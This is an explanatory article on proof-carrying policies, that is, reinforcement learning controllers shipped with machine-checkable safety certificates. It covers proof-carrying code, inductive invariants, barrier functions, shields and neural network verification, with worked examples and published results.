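# Proof-carrying policies: reinforcement learning policies that ship with machine-checkable safety proofs

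## What a proof-carrying policy is and why it needs a formal model

A proof-carrying policy is a decision rule for a machine, delivered with a mathematical certificate that the rule is safe. The rule is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The recipient checks the rule and its certificate with a small program. If the check passes, the rule meets a stated safety requirement in a stated mathematical model of its surroundings, and the recipient doesn't need to trust the maker, the training process or the software that found the certificate. The idea goes back to operating systems research in the 1990s, which applied it to ordinary programs.

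### Proof-carrying code

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way for an operating system kernel to run machine code from an untrusted source. The kernel has unrestricted access to memory, so a faulty or malicious routine inside it can corrupt everything else. The usual defences are to interpret the untrusted code instruction by instruction or to insert a check before each memory access, and both slow it down. In Necula and Lee's method, the designer of the host system publishes safety rules, and the supplier of the code proves that it obeys them and attaches the proof to the binary. The host checks the proof once, when it loads the code, and then runs the code at full speed.

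Their test case was the packet filter, a short routine that checks whether each packet arriving from the network should go to a particular application. A filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area of memory, and may write only to the scratch area. It may branch only forward, which guarantees that it finishes, and it must not change certain processor registers.

To connect a proof with machine code, the host turns the program into a logical formula, working backward from the last instruction to the first. Every load adds the condition that its address is readable at that point, and every store adds the condition that its address is writable. The finished formula states that all these conditions hold for every starting state the host allows (the packet is at least 64 bytes long, for instance). The supplier must find a proof of this formula. The host then recomputes the formula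 from the binary it received and checks whether the attached proof proves it. If an attacker changes the code, the formula normally changes too, and the old proof no longer fits. In the rare case where the proof still fits, the changed code is also safe.

Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language and measured what the scheme cost on a 175-megahertz workstation.

| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Whole binary, with proof (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
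|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proof was about three times as large as the code it covered. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds with a theorem prover that its makers called a toy, thousands of times longer than checking one. The checker was about five pages of C. Interpreted filters ran about ten times slower than the certified ones. For filter 4, the faster execution had made up for the checking time after 1,200 packets, a little over a second of traffic on the network used for the measurements.

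The four filters contained no loops. For a program that does loop, the supplier must also state a loop invariant, a condition that holds on every pass, because working backward through the instructions would otherwise never end. This matters for policies because a policy in use runs as a loop of observing and acting, and the most common kind of certificate for a policy is in effect a loop invariant.

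Proof-carrying code also needed a formal model. Its proofs are about an abstract machine, a description of the processor that leaves out its pipeline, cache and timing, so they apply to the real chip only as far as the chip behaves as described. That assumption is fairly safe for a chip, because the manufacturer builds it to match a manual. It is harder to justify for a policy that has to deal with roads and weather, which are not built to match one.

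### Policies, models and certificates

In reinforcement learning, a program observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, then receives a numerical reward and observes the new state. Training adjusts the program to increase the total reward. The trained program is called a policy, written π, and it maps each observed state to an action, though some policies draw the action at random from a distribution. When the policy is a neural network, its behaviour is practically impossible to work out from its weights, so it is close to a black box.

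The standard mathematical description of the setting is the Markov decision process. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write it as ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P gives the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, R is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. A safety proof mostly uses S, A and P, together with a set of starting states, and needs R and γ only if the property concerns the reward itself. If the model is deterministic, a function f replaces P and gives the single next state, s′ = f(s, a). When a fixed policy π chooses the actions, this becomes s′ = f(s, π(s)). This is called the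 closed loop, because the policy's action determines the next state, and that state determines the policy's next action.

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall. Its state consists of two whole numbers, its distance d from the wall and its speed v. At each step the policy changes v by −1, 0 or +1, without letting v fall below 0, and then d falls by the new v. If d drops below 0, the car has crashed. A designer might reward the car for every unit it travels and subtract a large penalty for a crash. Training on that reward should produce a policy that seldom crashes. But training maximizes the average reward over many runs, and a sufficiently rare crash hardly changes that average. A safety engineer wants d ≥ 0 at every later time, from every permitted starting state. A requirement like this, written in a formal language, is called a specification.

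Given a model M and a specification φ, a proof-carrying policy is a pair (π, c) of a policy and a certificate that a sound checker accepts when run on M, φ, π and c. A checker is sound if it accepts only when the closed loop of π and M satisfies φ. The recipient has to fix M and φ, as the kernel's designer did in 1996, because a producer who chose them could leave a wall out of the model. The checker can reject a safe policy because its certificate is bad, so a rejection doesn't show that the policy is unsafe.

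The closest published formulation of a proof-carrying policy is probably in Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri's *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023). Its training method, CAROL, returns a policy with a "machine-checkable certificate". The notation π ⊢<sub>c</sub> φ means that the policy π provably satisfies the property φ, with c as the proof. The learning problem is to find the pair (π, c) with the highest expected reward among the pairs for which this relation holds, so a high-reward policy without a certificate is not a solution.

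"Proof-carrying policy" is not a standard term. Yang and colleagues use the term "certified policies". *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) uses "neural proofs" for the combination of a proof rule, which lists the conditions a certificate must meet, and a neural network that meets them. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) covers any conventional program with a neural network inside it, and takes both the term "proof-carrying" and the idea from Necula. The term is spreading to related problems. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a proof with each tool call an AI agent makes, but no proof about the agent as a whole.

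The term "policy certificate" is easily confused with "proof-carrying policy", but in reinforcement learning theory it means a bound on how far the current policy's expected return falls short of the best possible return. *Policy Certificates* (2018) introduced the term, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such bounds as a test before deployment. These bounds hold with high probability, and they concern performance rather than safety. If the reward function penalizes crashes too little, a policy can be nearly optimal and still crash.

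### The braking car, worked in full

Proving the car safe requires a condition stronger than d ≥ 0 that, whenever it holds, still holds one step later. The condition d ≥ 0 alone does not have this property. At d = 0 and v = 3, the car has not crashed, yet even full braking takes it to speed 2 and distance −2. A good policy would never get into that state, but d ≥ 0 does not exclude it.

Such a condition is an inductive invariant. It is a set I of states with three properties:

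1. Every starting state lies in I.
2. No unsafe state lies in I.
3. From any state in I, one step of the closed loop leads to a state in I.

By induction, the car is in I after any number of steps, so it never crashes. A certificate of this kind is short and takes little computation to check because the three conditions concern only single states or single steps, even though the conclusion covers runs of unlimited length.

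For the car, the natural candidate comes from the stopping distance. A car that brakes at every step from speed v covers (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 + 0 = v(v−1)/2 before it stands still. So let I be the set of states with

d ≥ v(v−1)/2.

Condition 2 holds because v(v−1)/2 is non-negative for every whole number v ≥ 0, so d ≥ 0 everywhere in I. Condition 3 must be checked for each of the three actions.

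Braking always preserves I. If v is at least 1, the new speed is v−1 and the new distance is d − (v−1). Since d ≥ v(v−1)/2,

d − (v−1) ≥ v(v−1)/2 − (v−1) = (v−1)(v−2)/2,

and the right-hand side is exactly what I requires at speed v−1. If v is 0, braking leaves the car where it is.

Holding speed leaves v alone and takes the distance to d − v. The new state lies in I if d − v ≥ v(v−1)/2, that is, if

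d ≥ v(v+1)/2.

Accelerating takes the speed to v+1 and the distance to d − (v+1). At speed v+1 the invariant requires a distance of (v+1)v/2, so the old distance must satisfy

d ≥ (v+1)v/2 + (v+1) = (v+1)(v+2)/2.

At v = 3 the three thresholds are 3, 6 and 10. With 3, 4 or 5 units left, the policy has to brake. With 6 to 9 it may also hold its speed, and with 10 or more it may take any action. Below 3 no policy is safe, since even full braking covers 3 units. The invariant is therefore as large as it can be, and a policy that keeps to it gives up no safe option. In more realistic problems, however, the producer typically finds a smaller invariant than the ideal one, so the certificate covers fewer states than the policy could handle.

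The producer ships the network's weights and the formula v(v−1)/2. The recipient already holds the update rule, the definition of a crash and the set of starting states, for example a stationary car anywhere up to 100 units from the wall. Condition 1 is immediate to check because the formula gives 0 at v = 0. The checker can test condition 3 by going through every case. The distance never grows, so d stays at or below 100, which limits the speed within I to 14 and leaves 1,060 states. For each state, the checker runs the network once, applies the update rule and tests whether the new distance is at least v(v−1)/2 at the new speed.

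Suppose the network's only flaw is that it accelerates at d = 9, v = 3. The next state is d = 5, v = 4, where the invariant requires d ≥ 6. The checker rejects the pair and can report the offending state. The check doesn't depend on how the producer trained the network or found the formula. If somebody alters the weights in transit, the checker tests the altered network, much as the kernel recomputed its formula from the binary it received.

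Going through every case works only because the states are whole numbers. Komendantskaya gives a continuous version, in which a car with a constant braking rate B stays safe if its distance exceeds v²/2B, the counterpart of v(v−1)/2. She requires full braking in every such state, which is enough for safety, but a car under this rule may never speed up. The separate thresholds for holding and accelerating allow a policy to do something useful. With real-valued states, condition 3 becomes a claim about infinitely many points, and proving it takes a neural network verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's outputs for every input in a region. Marzari and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, so in the worst case the known methods need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. The checker then no longer fits in five pages of C, unless the verifier can produce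 a proof for a simpler program to check.

### Why a proof about the network is not enough

A neural network verifier can prove many things about a network without a model of the world. For example, it can prove that the car's network brakes at every speed whenever d ≤ 5, but the car may still crash. If the car starts at d = 12 and v = 5, a state inside the invariant, and the network holds its speed, the distance falls to 7. This is still above 5, and the network holds the speed again. At d = 2 it brakes, as the proof guarantees, but the new speed of 4 carries the car to d = −2. The proof is correct, but it only bounds the network's output and doesn't cover how far the car travels while slowing down.

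The facts about travel come from the model's update rule, and the thresholds 3, 6 and 10 follow from that rule alone. On ice, where braking might take effect only at every second step, the same network would hit the wall from d = 3 and v = 3, so the thresholds would have to be larger.

Komendantskaya splits the argument into three lemmas. The first is that the network has some property of its inputs and outputs, which a network verifier can prove. The second translates this property from the network's internal numbers, typically scaled to lie between −1 and 1, to physical quantities such as distances and speeds. The third is that any controller with the physical property keeps the whole system safe. Its proof depends on the equations of motion and usually needs a different kind of prover.

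ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a large table of turn advisories by solving a Markov decision process, and developers later compressed the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. These networks became a common test bed for neural network verifiers. Most of the published proofs concern a single run of a network, for example that it commands a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) instead analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft over time. They used a simple model of flight with generous assumptions: perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. They then worked backwards from states in which the two aircraft are less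 than 500 feet apart at the same height, looking for a path from a permitted starting state.

They found such paths, usually in under a minute. In one, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's line of flight when the system commands a turn that takes it back into the intruder's path. Random simulation was much worse at finding such cases. When the height difference also closes, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced on average 0.07 collisions, or about one in 21 million, so a developer who relied on simulation alone could easily have seen none.

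The same study contains a successful closed-loop proof, though its guarantee holds only under quite narrow conditions. Bak and Tran proved that a version of the controller that rounds its inputs to a grid avoids collisions when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found a collision in the original system.

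Marzari and colleagues divide the whole field in the same way, into step-wise methods, which examine one decision at a time, and multi-step methods, which examine the policy and its environment together over time. Only three entries in their comparison of tools are multi-step. They also point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate. Single-step checks are still useful. Condition 3 in the car example is one, but we need the model to know which single-step condition to check.

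The need for a model is awkward for reinforcement learning, since much of the method's appeal is that it works without one. A policy can learn from a simulator or the physical world without anyone writing P down. Yang and colleagues' proof technique needs explicit transition rules, which reinforcement learning does not supply. CAROL therefore learns a model from data alongside the policy, and its certificates hold only with high probability because the learned model may be inaccurate.

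The model is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to mean what it appears to mean. The trusted base also includes the specification, the checker (some researchers have proved checkers correct by machine), and the match between the network that passed the check and the one that later runs. The guaranteed safe AI framework, a 2024 proposal for certifying advanced AI systems, starts from a similar division into world model, specification and verifier. The producer's tools are outside the trusted base. A checker cannot detect errors in the model because it relies on the model to check the proof.

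### The properties that certificates cover

Staying in a safe set forever, as the car does, is called invariance, or often just safety. For systems with real-valued states, the certificate is commonly a barrier function, which assigns each state a number that is at most zero at every initial state, positive at every unsafe state, and never goes from zero or below to above zero during a run. For the car, v(v−1)/2 − d is a barrier function. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) gives the continuous-time version of the last condition: the function must be decreasing wherever it equals zero.

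A car that never moves satisfies invariance. To rule out such policies, a specification can demand a reach-avoid property, which *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) defines as being in the goal region at some time and never being in the unsafe region. For example, the car might have to stop within two units of the wall without touching it. Proving this requires a measure of progress as well as an invariant. Abate compares such measures with the ranking functions that computer scientists use to show that a program terminates. A ranking function has a lowest possible value and decreases at every step, so the program cannot run forever.

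Stability goes further and requires the system to converge to a target state and remain there. The certificate is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls along every trajectory. Edwards and colleagues point out that such a function may show only that states in some region around the target converge to it, without showing how large the region is. To cover a given set of starting states, the producer must also show that the set fits inside a level set of the function on which all the conditions hold. Edwards and colleagues build more complicated requirements by combining arriving, avoiding and remaining. *Fossil 2.0* (2023), a software tool that searches for functions of this kind, uses much the same scheme and also handles models that move in discrete steps.

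When the model includes chance, a policy often cannot guarantee safety. If the brakes can fail at any step, some runs end in a crash whatever the policy does, so the sensible specification is a probability bound, for example a crash probability of at most one in a thousand. For a fixed policy and finitely many states, the certificate can be a list of numbers x(s), one for each state. The checker tests that x(s) is never negative, that it is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and that everywhere else it is at least the expected value of x one step later. If the list passes, each x(s) is an upper bound on the probability of a crash starting from s. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) develops certificates on this principle for general finite Markov decision processes, along with a formally verified checker, and uses them to certify the reference results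 of a standard benchmark collection. The algorithms in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) can return a scheduler, meaning a policy, along with an independently checkable certificate. For small finite models, this is effectively a proof-carrying policy, though with no neural network in it.

Some requirements concern the order or repetition of events, such as visiting the depot again and again or never entering the yard before the gate opens. Temporal logic expresses these with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The usual method translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that tracks how much of the requirement the run has met so far, and then analyses the automaton and the model together. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combination can be exponentially larger than the original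 system. Certificates exist for these requirements too, at least for finite models. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers ω-regular properties, which include everything expressible in linear temporal logic, and allows several such requirements at once.

Robustness concerns how a policy behaves when its view of the state is slightly wrong. If the car's distance sensor can be off by one unit in either direction, the policy has to assume the worst, so at v = 3 it may hold its speed only if the sensor reads at least 7 and accelerate only if it reads at least 11. Yang and colleagues apply robustness to reward. The property they certify is that no adversary who shifts the observations within given limits can lower the policy's expected reward by more than a fixed amount. The certificate is a sequence of boxes, one for each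 time step, that together contain every state the adversary could bring about. In their small example, the state starts at 1 and the policy chooses an action equal to the state it observes. Each step earns the sum of state and action, and the next state is this sum plus random noise with mean zero. Without interference, two steps earn 6 on average. If the adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.5, the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second state, noise aside, between 1.5 and 2.5. The lowest expected rewards for the two steps are then 1.5 and 2.5, so the policy is guaranteed an expected total of at least 4.

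## Proofs about which actions are allowed, from 2018

In the braking-car example, the permitted actions follow from the car's update rule alone. An engineer can therefore prove once, without analysing the network, that any policy restricted to these actions is safe, and then use reinforcement learning to choose among them. The restriction still has to be enforced, and in the early designs a small program that runs alongside the network does this by screening its output.

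### A proof about a controller with choices

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) presents a design called Justified Speculative Control. It starts from a model in differential dynamic logic, which Platzer developed for hybrid systems, where a computer makes decisions at separate moments while physical quantities change continuously in between.

A model in this logic is a short program. Apart from ordinary assignments it can contain a differential equation, which lets physical time pass. The expression α ∪ β runs either α or β, α; β runs one after the other, and α∗ repeats α any number of times. A test ?F discards the run if F is false. The formula [α]φ is true in a state if φ holds after every possible run of α from there. A safety claim then usually has the form

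init → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe.

In words, if the system starts in a state that satisfies init, then "safe" holds no matter how often the controller (ctrl) acts and the physical system (plant) responds. Fulton and Platzer's simplest example is a car that either accelerates at rate A or coasts:

v ≥ 0 ∧ A > 0 → [((a := A ∪ a := 0); {p′ = v, v′ = a})∗] v ≥ 0.

The formula doesn't specify which of the two options the car takes or for how long. This makes the controller nondeterministic, so a proof about it covers every policy that picks from its options, by any method. Because A remains a symbol, the proof also covers every positive acceleration. Engineers do these proofs in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for the logic, and the central step is again to find a loop invariant.

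Their main example is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another without hitting it. Let r be the gap between the cars and w the rate at which the gap grows, so that w is negative when the follower is closing in. The controller acts at least every T seconds and has three options. It may always drop back, which raises w at rate A. It may hold w constant only if w is zero. It may close in, which lowers w at rate B, only if

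r + wT − BT²/2 ≥ (w − BT)²/2A.

The left-hand side is the gap after T seconds of closing in. The right-hand side is the distance the follower would then need to stop closing in under maximum braking. This condition is the continuous form of the braking car's threshold for acceleration. If r is at least w²/2A at the start, the cars never collide.

### From the proof to a learning algorithm

A learning program can't do much with a formula about all possible runs. It needs a yes or no about the numbers in front of it. ModelPlex, a method that Mitsch and Platzer published in 2016, turns the proved formula into arithmetic conditions that a computer can evaluate during operation, along with a proof that the conditions are correct. It produces two kinds of condition:

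- The controller monitor takes a state and an action, and is true if the proved controller could have taken that action in that state.
- The model monitor takes a state, an action and the state that followed. It is true only if the action was a permitted one and the physical change also fits the differential equations. If the car in the simplest example accelerated for t seconds, for instance, its speed must have risen by exactly At.

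The monitors may raise false alarms, but they don't pass a transition that the model rules out.

At each step, Justified Speculative Control first applies the model monitor to the previous state, the last action and the current state. If the result is true, the learner may choose only among actions that pass the controller monitor. If it is false, the learner may choose any action. After acting, the learner observes the new state and updates its estimates as usual.

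The safety theorem has two conditions. The formula init → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe must be valid, and the environment must fit the model, which means that whenever the proved controller permits an action, the plant's equations permit the actual result. Under these conditions, every state that occurs during learning is safe. The theorem holds for any learning algorithm, because the proof assumes only that the learner picks from the set of actions it receives. It extends to the trained policy if a fallback policy already known to be safe is available.

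Fulton and Platzer lift the restriction when the model fails because the proof that the permitted actions are safe depends on the model. Once the world departs from the model, no proof supports those actions, and the learner is "justified" in speculating. This reasoning is logically correct but debatable as engineering, because an action that is safe in a slightly wrong model is probably safer than an arbitrary one. The model monitor also detects a deviation only after it has happened, which may be too late.

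### The cruise-control experiments

Fulton and Platzer tried the method with Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for each action in each state. They ran the trained policies from 12,848 starting states, excluding those where even full braking ends in a crash. In the table below, "behind" means that the follower brakes so often that it loses the leader, and "steady" means that it neither crashes nor loses the leader.

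| Training steps | Crash, with monitors | Behind, with monitors | Steady, with monitors | Crash, without | Behind, without | Steady, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The zeros are what the theorem predicts, but the policies perform poorly. After 100,000 steps, the policy trained with monitors still lost the leader from 96% of the starting states. According to the paper's text, the method has fewer such states than ordinary Q-learning, but the paper's table shows more than five times as many. The method does have more steady states, 473 against 72. Ordinary Q-learning is also a weak baseline, since it still crashed from 82% of the starting states at the end of training.

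In a second experiment, the simulator violated the model by moving the follower two units closer to the leader with a probability of 5%, so the theorem no longer applied. The policies trained with monitors crashed from 3, 7 and 5 starting states after the three lengths of training, while ordinary Q-learning crashed from more than 10,500 each time. Fulton and Platzer also tested a variant that rewards the learner, once it is outside the model, for returning to states that fit the model. With a 50% chance of disturbance, the variant crashed from 34 starting states and the original method from 41. With a 5% chance, the variant crashed from 2 and the original from 3, so the benefit is small at best.

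### Shields from temporal logic

Writing a KeYmaera X proof takes an expert. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the permitted actions automatically, but with a much coarser model. Their method builds a component called a shield from a safety requirement in temporal logic and an abstraction, a finite description of the environment that allows for everything the real environment might do.

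The construction treats the problem as a game in which, each round, the environment picks the next observation and the system picks an action. The system loses if the requirement is ever violated. A standard algorithm finds the winning region, the set of states from which the system can avoid losing whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if the next state is certain to be in this region.

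One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The learner optimizes the heater's energy use, which depends on the water level in an unknown way. The game for this tank has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres before the valve may close again. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, which is enough for three seconds of outflow and leaves 1 litre in the tank.

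A shield can sit before or after the learner. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield works even with a policy that has finished learning. Unsafe actions can remain in the final policy whether training penalizes a replaced action or credits it with the reward of its replacement, so the shield has to stay on permanently.

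Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield is correct as long as the environment fits the abstraction. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. Building each shield for two grid worlds, a simulated car and the tank took two seconds or less. Learning in those settings was mostly faster with a shield. In the grid worlds this was partly because the learner could update its estimates for several actions at once when the shield rejected an action. In *Seaquest*, an Atari game about a submarine with limited oxygen, the shield prevented violations without affecting performance. The network's only input in that test was the screen, whereas the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A physical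 system would need sensors good enough to supply this information.

If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the system wins the game, and the shield permits every action from then on. Justified Speculative Control also lifts its restrictions when the model fails, but it tests the model at every step and restores the restrictions once the observations fit the model again.

Work on shields continues, much of it on wider classes of requirement. *Follow the STARs* (2025) handles ω-regular requirements, which go beyond what a safety game can express, and applies its shields to policies that have already learned. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) covers requirements that contain parameters. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) covers probabilistic models, where the shield must enforce a limit on the probability of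 harm. *RECREG* (2026) uses recovery to enforce regular safety properties, which a finite automaton can track, such as the three-second rule for the valve. Among theorem-proving approaches, *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) develops shields for models with uncertain parameters.

### A simple program that stands in for the network

A finite game doesn't model a pendulum or a drone well, because their states and actions are real numbers. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) starts from a trained network and looks for a much simpler policy that imitates it and that a solver can prove safe. For an upright pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, one such policy is to apply a force of −12.05η − 5.87ω.

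The proof is a polynomial barrier function E, usually of degree 4, that never increases from one step to the next. The search for the program and the search for E run together:

1. Pick a starting state that no proof covers yet.
2. Search for a linear rule that acts like the network around that state and stays out of unsafe states in simulation.
3. Ask a solver for a barrier function for this rule. If it finds none, halve the region of starting states and return to step 2.
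4. If it finds one, add the rule to the program, to be used wherever E ≤ 0, and repeat until the proofs cover all starting states.

The loop may run forever, but it finished on all 15 benchmarks. In operation, the shield uses the model to predict the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is inside the proved region, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the simple program acts instead, and its proof guarantees that the system stays in the region.

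Zhu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 5,000 steps each on every benchmark. In seven of the 15 benchmarks, the unshielded network never failed and the shield never intervened. The table shows one of these seven and five of the other eight. Overhead is the extra running time due to the shield, and the last two columns give the average number of steps until the system settles.

| Benchmark | State variables | Failures without shield | Interventions | Overhead | Steps, shielded network | Steps, program alone |
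|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.37% | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shield prevented every failure. The program is safe by itself, but the network is still useful because the program alone took between about 3% and 250% longer to settle across the 15 benchmarks, as the last two columns show.

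The simple program was also hard to learn without the network as a guide. When Zhu and colleagues limited the pendulum's control force to between −1 and 1, they could not train a linear rule directly, despite much tuning, but imitating a network quickly produced one that they could prove safe.

A shield is also quicker to replace than a network. A network trained on the original pendulum failed 77 times in 1,000 runs on a pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier. Building a new shield took 581 seconds, while training a network of that size took at least 1,500. The new shield prevented all the failures but intervened 8,748 times.

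In their proofs, Zhu and colleagues replace the differential equations with steps of 0.01 seconds, assuming that the rate of change stays constant within each step. Differential dynamic logic avoids this approximation, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge can be poor for strongly nonlinear systems. Their model can include bounded disturbances, but their shield has no counterpart to the model monitor, so it would not detect if its predictions were wrong.

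### A query about the network in place of a filter

A shield resembles the check before every memory access that Necula and Lee wanted to eliminate with proof-carrying code. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, eliminate the corresponding check for policies. Like Justified Speculative Control, they start from a KeYmaera X proof about a nondeterministic controller, here called a control envelope, with its invariant I and its controller monitor. They then use a neural network verifier to check whether there is any state in I where the network's action fails the monitor.

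If there is no state in I where the network takes an action that the envelope forbids, a filter would never intervene, so the system can run without one. Under the paper's theorem, if a sound verifier finds no such state for a network g, then init → [(g; plant)∗] safe is valid, with no limit on time. The proof is by induction. The system starts in I, the network takes an action that the envelope permits, and the envelope's proof guarantees that the next state is also in I. The theorem prover doesn't handle the network's weights, so after retraining only the verifier, which doesn't handle the differential equations, has to run again.

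The question is hard to answer, partly because stopping distances depend on the square of the speed and the usual verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' algorithm, Mosaic, encloses each curved boundary between straight segments and divides the network's inputs into regions that don't overlap, so that an ordinary verifier can check each one. The approximation can produce false counterexamples, so Mosaic tests counterexamples with an exact solver. A network of ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, is made up of linear pieces, so the solver can test the single linear function that the network equals around a counterexample instead of the whole network. For one collision-avoidance problem, simple rewriting could have produced 39 trillion separate queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

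Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control network had four layers of 64 units. About 3% of its inputs led to actions outside the envelope, and some of these ended in crashes. They trained it further, starting about 13% of the runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, the network was provably safe except at gaps below 0.08 units, where it still needs a backup emergency brake. The proof took 124 seconds. They also tried four tools that follow the network and the car together for a limited time, on 0.009% of the same states. Only one of them proved anything. It took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds.

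The harder test was a set of eight networks for vertical collision avoidance in aircraft, each with 270 units. Each network covers one advisory that the pilot may already have received, such as "do not climb". For intruders in level flight, two of the eight were proved safe, each within 21 minutes, but the proofs leave out the "clear of conflict" output. Both networks also have counterexamples when the intruder climbs or descends. The other six failed with intruders in level flight, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs each. In one case, the aircraft is already climbing on the system's advice when the network advises a steep descent, and six seconds later the two aircraft nearly collide.

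An action outside the envelope won't necessarily cause an accident, because the envelope may be stricter than necessary. But the method finds dangers that testing misses. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind. It performed very well on average, but the analysis found it unsafe in large parts of its input space, where an unlikely gust could make it fail.

These networks, with 270 units, were large for a proof that covers every input, but they are tiny by the standards of current machine learning. The worst-case running time doubles with each added unit. The method also requires an envelope that has already been proved, and such envelopes exist for cars and aircraft but not for most tasks. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the theorem prover to a neural network that controls a car.

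### What each design delivers, and what a filter costs

| Design | Policy | Proof | Active in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulton and Platzer | any learned policy, with monitors | KeYmaera X proof of the controller, and a proof that the monitors match it | policy and monitors |
| Alshiekh and colleagues | any learned policy, with a shield | general proof that the construction yields correct shields | policy and shield |
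| Zhu and colleagues | network, with a simple backup program | polynomial invariant for the program | network, state prediction and program |
| Teuber and colleagues | network | KeYmaera X proof of the envelope, and the verifier's answer about the network | network |

All four fit the definition of a proof-carrying policy if the filter counts as part of the policy, but the recipient has different things to check in each case. The recipient can test Zhu and colleagues' polynomial against three inequalities. Alshiekh and colleagues supply no certificate for the individual shield, so the recipient must either trust the program that built it or confirm that every state in the winning region has an action that keeps the system there. Teuber and colleagues' theorem assumes that the verifier, a large program, is sound.

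The most visible drawback of a filter is the running time it adds. Across Zhu and colleagues' 15 benchmarks, this overhead ranged from 2.03% to 21.31%, with a median of 5.23%, though they describe it in their introduction as "less than a few percent". A more permissive invariant lets more of the network's actions through but takes longer to evaluate. In a separate test on the self-driving car, raising the polynomial's degree from 4 to 8 reduced interventions by only 4% and increased the overhead from 6.97% to 26.85%.

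The loss of good actions is harder to measure. Zhu and colleagues report how quickly the shielded network settles, but not how quickly the unshielded one does, so their data don't show how much shielding itself affects performance. Of the interventions on the oscillator, they found that 74% prevented an unsafe action and the rest were unnecessary. In the platoon of eight cars, every intervention was needed, but the network often chose another unsafe action right after a correction, and the backup program had to steer for several steps before the network could control the cars safely again. Alshiekh and colleagues' results suggest that a network trained with its filter in place can learn to work within the limits, but a filter added afterwards can push the network into situations it didn't encounter in training.

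Without a filter, these drawbacks disappear, but the network has to choose a safe action in every state in the invariant. A shield can make a network safe even if it fails in 371 of 1,000 runs on its own, whereas a verifier can only reject such a network, as it did with six of the eight collision-avoidance networks. The producer then has to retrain the network or go back to a filter.

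## Learned barrier and Lyapunov functions for neural policies, from 2019

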